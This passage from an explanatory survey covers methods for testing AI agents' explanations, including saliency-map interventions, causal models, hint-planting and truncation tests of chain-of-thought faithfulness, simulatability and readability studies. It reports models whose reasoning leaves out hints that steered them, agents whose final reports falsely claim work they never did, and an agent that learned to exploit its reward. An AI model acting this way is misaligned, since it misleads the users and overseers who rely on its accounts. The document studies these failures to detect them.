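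In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display. The researchers tried resetting the displayed score at intervals, setting it to random values, freezing it, and counting it down from 3,000. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps barely changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps also highlighted nearby enemies no more than distant ones, although watching the game had suggested otherwise.

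The Amidar score test is more convincing than the Breakout test because it measured what the agent did. The agent evidently depended on the score display in some way, but the maps didn't show which changes would hurt it. The Breakout test measured whether the highlight moved, not whether the agent still aimed at the gap, and an agent might aim at gaps in only one part of the wall. Atrey and colleagues claim only that the explanation fails for some gaps. They tested one type of agent on two games, and recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

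Testing by intervention has since spread to language-model agents, as in the replay studies, but is still far from standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a running state partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three. A judge that reads a finished log and names the cause of a failure makes the same kind of inference as someone who sees a highlighted gap and concludes that the agent was aiming at it.

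### Causal models and simulated futures

Some agents follow a decision process that researchers can write out in full. Testing a reason then becomes a calculation. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, do this for Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, the probability T of each result and the reward R for it. The value of a state is

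V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and γ discounts later rewards. Their causal model has rewards and probabilities feeding into values, and values feeding into the choice of action. A second model covers features of the current state, such as the agent's position. To test a possible cause, the method changes it and recomputes the action. The definition of a cause lets other variables change at the same time, provided that those changes alone would leave the action the same. Each cause gets a responsibility score, which is lower if more of the other variables have to change first.

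In one example, a robot turned left instead of heading straight for a nearby goal. The strongest cause was that it had two steps left before breaking down (responsibility 0.85), followed by its position (0.68) and the ordinary ground it stood on (0.60). In another example, the reward at one of the goals had no influence on the robot's choice. The robot earned a small reward for each repair and planned to keep repairing itself, so it would never reach that goal. The explanation was accurate and showed that the objective was badly designed.

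The calculation is exact when the number of future steps is limited, but larger problems need approximations. The method doesn't suit language-model agents, because nobody can write out their decisions in equations like these. An analyst could apply it to a surrogate, but would then find the causes of the surrogate's decisions rather than the agent's. Nashed and colleagues also found that 189 people preferred their causal explanations of simulated driving to those from simpler methods. This is evidence that people like the explanations, but it doesn't test whether they are accurate.

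A simulator can take the place of the equations. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain a self-driving car's decisions with a method called CEMA:

1. Roll the scene back to before the action in question.
2. Simulate 100 alternative futures, in which the other vehicles behave in various plausible ways.
3. Compare the futures in which the car takes the action with those in which it doesn't.

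CEMA finds the car's purpose by taking the difference in average reward between the two groups, separately for travel time, collisions and so on. It finds which outside events mattered by fitting a logistic regression model that predicts the action from what the other vehicles do, then ranking their behaviour by its weight in the model. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the journey because the other vehicle would be slower.

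CEMA's explanations matched those of experts in all four scenarios. In a version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles, it had 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant, and still found the main causes. The results held with as few as five simulated futures and with less accurate predictions of the other vehicles' behaviour. In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other people, and trusted self-driving cars slightly more after seeing explanations.

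The expert explanations are not an independent standard, however. They came from the paper that introduced the car's planning system, and that paper's first author also worked on CEMA. People who built a planner should know how it decides, but with only four scenarios, the agreement may cover only obvious cases. CEMA also doesn't change one factor at a time. If the vehicle in front always slows down before turning, the simulated futures can't show whether the slowing or the turning mattered. CEMA can only find causes that its features describe and its simulator can vary.

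### Answering "why not?" in the user's own terms

The traveller wants to know why the agent didn't book B. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for answering questions of this form. The user proposes an alternative plan, and the explanation shows either that an action in that plan would fail or that the plan would have a higher cost than the agent's. The explanation uses only concepts supplied by people familiar with the task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a user might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The explanation is that the agent can walk left only if there is no skull on its left.

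The method finds such requirements by elimination. It lists every concept that was absent when the action failed, then samples similar states in which the action works. If a concept is also absent from one of those states, the action doesn't require it, so the method drops it. If no concepts remain, the method reports that the vocabulary is insufficient, which is much better than offering a reason that happens to fit.

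The software that recognises concepts makes mistakes, so the full method keeps a probability for each concept instead of dropping it outright. This gives the explanation a level of confidence, which can rise faster for rare concepts than for common ones. Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of being a requirement, and it appears in all ten observed states where the action works. If it appears in half of all states anyway, the probability rises to 0.999. If it appears in 95% of them, the probability rises only to about 0.63. These figures are invented and ignore recognition errors, but the experiments showed the same effect. The method chose the correct requirement every time, but in one case with a probability of only 0.511, because the concept was so common.

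In one study, 19 of 20 participants found an explanation that named the missing requirement more useful than one that only identified the failed action. In another, graduate students played a puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. The 23 who got explanations naming the missing requirement finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who got saliency maps took 134 seconds. The maps highlighted the switch but couldn't show that it had to be on, so some of the advantage probably came from the extra information.

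The confidence level applies to the rules of the task. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent decides soundly given its own model of the task, so if a plan would fail, the agent had reason to reject it. If the agent just books the last fare it opened, the statement "Booking B required a confirmed refund" could still get a very high probability, but it would justify the choice without giving the agent's actual reason.

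### Where these tests can mislead

Language models' outputs vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always pick the likeliest next word. Shah attributes this to shared hardware and numerical rounding in hosted models, and recommends reporting how often a replayed agent repeats its original action. Chance also affects the search for the step responsible for an outcome, because redrawing an early step redraws every later one too, which can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. He has validated this method only on small artificial models with planted causes.

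An altered state can also be unrealistic. Atrey and colleagues distinguish "distortion", which changes the pixels but not the game, from "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the experimenter meant to. In the flight test, a made-up terms page in an unfamiliar format could be a distortion that puts the agent off B. Reloading the whole site to fix B's page could be a fat-hand edit, because it might also update the prices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about histories that no longer match the world. If the assessor waits until the agent has paid for C and then edits the log to show that B's terms loaded, the agent will be in a situation that its own behaviour might never have produced. Restarting before the page request is safer.

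A decision may have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the agent also avoids flights that land after midnight, and B lands at 1 a.m. The agent would then reject B even if its page loaded, so Account 3 would fail the test, although the page failure was enough on its own to rule out B. To detect this, the assessor has to change both factors together as well as separately. The definition of a cause that Nashed and colleagues use allows for this, and gives each cause a lower responsibility score because another variable had to change first.

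Causes that work only in combination create the opposite problem. One of Shah's artificial runs fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, and redrawing both cuts it to 9%. The separate effects add up to 140 percentage points, but the total effect is 91. Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every order of redrawing the steps. A step contributes 70 points if it is redrawn first and 21 if it is redrawn second, so each gets 45.5. His program's estimates were 44 and 45.

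Some environments can't be rerun. A payment may be impossible to undo, fares change by the hour, and the airline may have fixed B's page since. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations. For the flight run, the assessor could replay recorded responses, but the log has no copy of B's terms because the agent never saw them, so someone would have to obtain or write them. The assessor could also sample the agent's next action without carrying it out, or compare later bookings in which a page happened to fail with ones in which it loaded. However, pages may fail more often at busy times, when fares also differ. If none of this is practical, the assessor can report that the log supports every fact in Account 3 but that the account's reason for the booking is untested.

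## Judging the reasons an agent gives for its own actions

Agents write three kinds of text about their own actions. They write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. They answer questions that users ask afterwards, such as "Why did you do that?". They also report what they did, usually at the end of the run.

Written reasoning can influence the action that follows, because the model's earlier words become part of its input. If the flight agent wrote "B's terms won't load, so check C", that sentence may have caused it to open C's page. The sentence may also have made no difference, and something the agent never wrote down may have mattered more. Leaving out such influences is the best-documented fault in written reasoning.

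An agent answers "Why did you do that?" after it has acted, so the answer can't have influenced the action. The model can reread the log and find a reason that fits, as anyone else could, and researchers disagree about how much it knows about itself beyond that. The main risk is that the answer is inaccurate, as Account 2 would be if the agent just books the last fare whose page it opened.

Final reports most often fail on soundness. Account 1's claim that the agent read B's terms is false whatever the agent's reasons were. Yang et al. and Smyth et al. found that false reports are common. Checking each claim against the log catches errors like these.

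Comparing the three kinds of text can help locate a fault. If the flight agent wrote "B's terms won't load" during the run and later reported having read them, the correct information was available to it when it wrote the report. That points to a fault in the reporting, not in the agent's tools, although it doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive.

Researchers have developed several tests of whether an agent's written reasoning, or its later answer about why it acted, gives the real reason for an action. They developed these tests mostly on language models answering single questions.

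### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, the experimenter plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Young ran a version of the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions:

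1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced cases

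For the flight agent, the hint could be a "Sponsored" tag on one of the fares. If the tag makes the agent switch to that fare but its reasoning cites only the refund terms, the reasoning has left out a cause of the switch.

Published rates at which models acknowledge hints vary widely. According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The 12 models Young tested averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, because a rate depends as much on the test as on the model.

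The definition of acknowledgement matters a lot. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any reasoning that contained certain keywords counted as acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
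|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the single judge's scores that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the first two hints. But by the keyword method, models acknowledged the professor more often than any other hint. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, the keyword method would pass this reasoning, while the judge might well fail it. The conclusion about social pressure depends on which method is right.

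The test also doesn't control for chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model may change its answer on a second attempt even if nothing else changes. A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to first place without adding any text, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It produced 186 switches to the target in 5,976 runs, though some of these may be real effects of the new order. If a similar number of the 650 cases in the first row were chance switches, the models had no influence from the hint to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the others would be about 50% rather than 35.5%. Repeating the unhinted questions would show how often answers change by chance.

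The kind of hint can also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only hints like leaked answer keys could make a model seem more open than it usually is.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out simply because the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it. Someone who sees only an agent's final message may miss influences that its reasoning mentions, so the assessor should ask for both.

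### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another approach is to keep the question the same and change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

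The researchers also replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of people own at least one television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all people who own at least four. It correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, so in this case its answer clearly followed the reasoning.

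The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems (AQuA), but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. To summarise the effect, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the shortened reasoning gave the same answer as the full version, and measured the area above that curve. An area of 0 means that shortening the reasoning never changed the answer.

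| Task | Area when cutting | Area when adding a mistake | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A low value doesn't prove that the stated reasons are wrong. The model could answer 96% of the ARC Easy questions without writing out any reasoning, so it had little need of it, but the reasoning may still have described correctly why the answer was right. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if the model writes it after settling on a conclusion. Even when an answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning can omit other influences.

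An assessor could adapt the test to the flight agent by restoring the run to just after it wrote "B's terms won't load" and changing the note to "B's terms confirm a refund". If the agent now books B, the note influences what it does. If it still books C, it may have ignored the note, or it may have detected that the note contradicts the error message in the log.

### When the reasoning leaves something out

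Hint tests and cutting tests can give conflicting results on the same piece of reasoning, because reasoning can leave out a hint and still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions for three small models. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. Replacing the reasoning in those failures with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

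Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so a missing hint may only mean that the model summarised. If so, the model should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They tested this with a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

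Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra attempts made little difference.

These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because a user normally sees only one attempt. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but the chance that a single attempt leaves the hint out is 87%.

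Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through reasoning that never mentioned it. This is good evidence that the reasoning mattered, but it also means that the hint steered the argument without the reader being told. They claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove the stated reasons false, and they are right. But if a "Sponsored" tag moved the agent from B to C, reasoning that omits the tag is incomplete in a way that matters, because the traveller needs to know about the tag even if the refund terms also played some part.

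### Predicting the model's other answers

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help someone predict what the model will do in other cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The score, called precision, is the share of such expectations that turn out right:

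precision = correct predictions ÷ all cases where the explanation implies an answer

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80% on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. On this test, reasoning written before the answer had little advantage over an explanation given afterwards.

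A score of 80% is hard to interpret because a reader could predict many of the answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without it and A₁ the accuracy with it, then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

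The second formula gives the gain from the explanation as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose someone predicts which fare the flight agent will book from each of 20 altered listings. They get 12 right after seeing only the original booking, and 15 right after also reading the agent's explanation. The gain is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and the normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375. A negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

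Mayne and colleagues prefer this measure to hint tests partly because they expect capable models to stop falling for hints, which would leave nothing to measure. In Young's study, however, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, although many of those hints were blatant.

The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model read short descriptions, made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. The altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that artificial edits can produce. Five language models, some of which were among the 18, made the predictions on 7,000 pairs of cases.

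Explanations from every model made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain varied widely by subject, with a normalised gain of 42.8% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), also found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Good results on medical records are therefore weak evidence of good results on flight bookings.

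Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues report a figure. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have been its whole reason.

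Explanations fall short of a perfect score partly because models answer inconsistently, and no explanation could predict that inconsistency. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this randomness limits the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B to 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

An explanation may improve predictions without reporting the model's own reasons, because any sensible explanation might help. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

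| Family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | From another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models explained themselves better than outside models did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage was small. An outside model's explanation produced 88% to 95% as much gain, even though that model had no information about how the first one had reached its answer. Most of the gain seems to come from criteria that different models share, which an outside model can describe just as well.

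All the predictors in this study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. None of these studies tested predictions of an agent's behaviour over many steps, where an explanation of one choice may reveal little about the next.

### Reasoning between the steps of a run

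An agent's reasoning has to connect what it has just seen with what it does next. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examine these connections in search agents, which alternate between written reasoning and web-style queries until they answer a question. They score each run on three links:

- *Reasoning to search*: does the query follow from a need for information that the agent has just expressed? A model judge or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment decides.
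- *Retrieved text to reasoning*: does the next piece of reasoning make proper use of what the search returned? A model judge fails reasoning that ignores the text, contradicts it or makes unsupported claims.
- *Reasoning to answer*: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer? The main check is whether the answer's key words appear there.

In the flight run, the reason "B's terms won't load, so check C" would pass the second check, and opening C's page would pass the first. The reason "B's terms rule out a refund" would fail the second check because the agent never saw those terms.

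The table gives results for four agents on HotpotQA, the same kind of multi-fact questions that Vineis and colleagues used.

| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning to search | Retrieved text to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch (base version) | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
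| DeSA (7B) | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents answered about the same number of questions correctly, but their scores for using retrieved text ranged from 16% to 58.6%, so the number of correct answers is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues describe all the agents as strong on the link from reasoning to search, which doesn't fit DeSA's score of 25.6%.

An agent can score low without misreading anything. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often went straight to its next query without commenting on the documents it had just retrieved, and this omission counts the same as misreading a document. The scores also depend on the scorer. For a smaller version of DeSA, the judge passed 36.1% of the links from reasoning to search and the entailment model passed 63.6%, and the two agreed on fewer than half of the cases. Checking for key words can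 mistake a contradiction for support, since "it can't be Paris" contains the word needed to support the answer "Paris".

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a reward for using retrieved text properly. Across seven sets of questions, the average score for proper use rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the score rose to 76.6%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They attribute this to the model learning to exploit the reward, so a high score may partly reflect learning to score well rather than better use of the text.

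Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, check an agent's reasoning before it acts. Each step s gets a support score Γ(s) between 0 and 1, according to how well the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence justify it. A step counts as unfaithful if its score falls below a threshold ε, which they set at 0.5. For a line of reasoning with L steps,

U = (number of steps with Γ(s) < ε) ÷ L

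If the flight agent wrote four steps and only "C is the cheapest refundable fare" fell below 0.5, U would be 0.25. The method, called SAVER, works as follows:

1. Prompt the model to reason about the task in four different styles.
2. Select two of the results that differ in structure.
3. Audit each step for six faults: a missing assumption, an unmet precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction or an overgeneralisation.
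4. Rewrite only the faulty steps and audit again, for up to ten rounds.
5. Act on the better of the two.

In one example, the agent needed an arena's seating capacity and guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the guess, and the agent replaced it with a figure from a source. An audit of the flight agent could have flagged the claim about the cheapest fare before the agent paid.

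On HotpotQA with a small Llama model, the share of unfaithful steps was 27.4% with ordinary written reasoning and 9.1% with SAVER. The share of runs with no detected fault rose from 24.9% to 81.4%. However, the same audit protocol was used to guide the repairs and to count the remaining faults, so these figures partly measure how well SAVER passes its own audit. An independent check by people would be more convincing.

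Repairing the reasoning also didn't improve the answers. Without the repair stage, 37.6% of steps were unfaithful, yet 44.0% of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 43.7% for the full method. Perhaps the answers didn't depend much on the faulty steps. Testing this would require cutting or altering those steps to see whether the answers change, as Lanham and colleagues did.

The checks by Zhou and by Yuan come closest to testing soundness, because they assess whether each step fits the evidence and the steps around it. An agent that always books the last fare it opened could pass both checks every time by writing a flawless argument for that fare.

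### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models give of themselves. Theirs is an opinion paper without experiments. They raise three problems with tests that change an input and watch the output:

- The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a change in the answer may be chance.
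- Models can react to trivial edits, such as a missing comma, so two inputs that look alike to people may not be alike to the model.
- A model may rely on background knowledge instead of the input. It may still call a review positive after someone has deleted every word that expressed an opinion.

The first two problems are real but measurable. Repeated runs without the edit show how often the answer changes by chance, and runs with a trivial edit show how sensitive the model is to wording. Many published tests, including Young's, omit these controls, which is a reason to add them. On the third, Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such a result can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is probably wrong about those words.

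The prediction results are harder to reconcile with their position. Mayne and colleagues used real records, changed up to two features at once and estimated how much randomness limited the scores, which addresses much of the criticism. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote because, they say, it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

They also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful at all, because a model has no access to the process that generates its output. Models' advantage in explaining themselves counts against the strict version of this claim. Some of that advantage could come from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too. Their advantage was also the smallest, at 1.7 percentage points, so the evidence supports only a modest amount of self-knowledge.

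Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather ask whether self-explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. They suggest treating these explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. For example, a model might set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still need a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

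How much it matters whether the agent gave its real reason depends on what the reader wants to know. A traveller deciding whether to keep the ticket can check that C's terms allow a refund, and doesn't need to know whether the agent booked it for that reason. But to decide whether to let the agent book the next trip, the traveller needs to know how it chooses, and can't learn that from a good argument for C.

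## Measuring interpretability: whether the reader can follow

An explanation can be sound and accurate without the traveller understanding it. "A timeout on the second GET request forced selection of the next verified candidate" gives roughly the same reason as Account 3, but few travellers could work out from it why they had paid £15 more. It is also shorter than Account 3, with 14 words instead of 18.

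### Counting and asking

Some measures don't require testing an explanation on readers. An assessor can count the words in the explanation, the separate reasons it gives and the terms its reader would have to learn. For a surrogate model, assessors usually count rules and input features. Counting takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a count only indicates difficulty if someone has shown that the thing counted makes explanations harder to follow.

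Testing comprehension requires questions whose answers follow from the explanation alone. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used three kinds of question. For Account 3, they might be:

- *Prediction*: on another trip, the cheapest fare's terms won't load and a dearer fare has a confirmed refund. Which should the agent book, going by the account? (The dearer one.)
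- *Verification*: on another trip, the agent booked a fare without opening its terms. Does this fit the account? (No.)
- *Counterfactual*: if B's terms had loaded and confirmed a refund, would the agent still have booked C? (No.)

The assessor marks the answers against the account, whereas simulatability tests compare predictions with what the agent does. If the agent really books the last fare it opened, a reader who gives these three answers has correctly understood an inaccurate account. Some answers are easy to guess, so it helps to have a second group answer the questions without seeing the account.

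The assessor can also time the readers and ask how hard they found each question. Two explanations may produce equally good answers but take very different amounts of work. (A questionnaire about clarity records only the reader's impression.)

### What slows readers down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and told them that a computer had learned the tastes of various aliens. Each question showed some facts about an alien, a list of if-then rules about its preferences, and a recommended meal. Participants judged whether the meal followed from the rules. Others did the same with symptoms and medicines. Using aliens stopped people from relying on what they already knew.

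The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could control three things:

- Size: 2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 items in each line's recommendation.
- New concepts: between one and five, either defined on a separate line and then used by name, or spelled out wherever they applied.
- Repetition: how many times each condition appeared, from one to five.

Lage and colleagues, largely the same team, ran a similar experiment with 900 people and all three kinds of question. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

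| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one more item per recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| concepts spelled out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| one more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

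Most of the figures for items and repetitions are too uncertain to rely on. New concepts slowed people down in all four columns. In the later study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. The earlier study found that the same increase in length added much more time, 26 to 30 seconds. It used only verification questions, which might explain some of the difference. The later paper also contradicts itself on length. Its text calls the effect significant only for meals, but its p-values are much smaller for medicines.

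People answered faster when the rules spelled out each concept than when they used its name, although both teams had expected names to help. A named concept adds a line to find and a definition to remember. The definitions were also arbitrary. For example, an alien counted as "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news. A term that readers already know, such as "refundable", should slow them down much less. Each concept also appeared only a couple of times, so a name might still help in an explanation that uses it twenty times. For a short account like the flight agent's, "B's terms would not load" is probably better than "B was unverified" with a definition of "unverified" elsewhere.

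The changes had much less effect on errors. Lage and colleagues found that none of them significantly affected accuracy. In the earlier study, accuracy on the medicine questions fell with more lines but rose with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully.

Both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the later study, only 367 of the 900 remained. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules and were trying to answer correctly. A traveller skimming a message at the airport might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

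The kind of question had a bigger effect on errors. In the later study's experiment on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a prediction question. Answering "Why not B?" requires similar reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, so an assessor who asks only prediction questions could overestimate how well readers understand an explanation.

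Participants reported more difficulty when they took longer to answer. This may mean that people can tell when an explanation is hard to use. But Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, which could also make them dislike slow questions.

### Putting a price on size

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four measures that don't require readers. R counts the rules in an explanation, and F counts the input features used to produce it. D is the difference in performance between the agent's model and the logic presented as the explanation, and S measures how stable the explanation is when the data change slightly. Only R and F concern size. Each subtracts a penalty from a performance score:

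penalty = λ × L, where L = size − c if size is greater than c, and 0 otherwise

Here c is the number of rules or features that readers can handle before a penalty applies, and λ is the penalty for each one above c. With λ = 0.005, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02 if c = 1 and nothing if c = 5. For features, Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in mind.

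The choice of λ can decide the result. Suppose one surrogate predicts 94% of the flight agent's bookings with 12 rules, another predicts 90% with three rules, and c = 1.

| λ | 12 rules, 94% agreement | 3 rules, 90% agreement | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.885 | 0.890 | 3 rules |
| 0.004 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 12 rules |

The formula does not specify the value of λ. Rosenfeld suggests setting it through user studies, and the alien experiments show why this is necessary. In the later study, one new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines, so a measure that counts only rules would miss most of the difficulty. Rosenfeld allows a constructed feature to count as a single feature, provided the intended user understands it as well as an ordinary one.

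Rosenfeld prefers such measures mainly because user studies can suffer from confirmation bias, especially when the explanation doesn't match the agent's logic. This is a good reason to test accuracy separately, but counting rules still doesn't test comprehension. The sentence about the GET request, for example, would score well on any measure of length.

### When a longer explanation helps

Size penalties assume that shorter explanations are better, which isn't always true. Kulesza and colleagues varied how truthfully (soundness) and how fully (completeness) explanations described a music recommender, and examined people's mental models of how it worked. According to Narayanan and colleagues, completeness was important for building accurate mental models.

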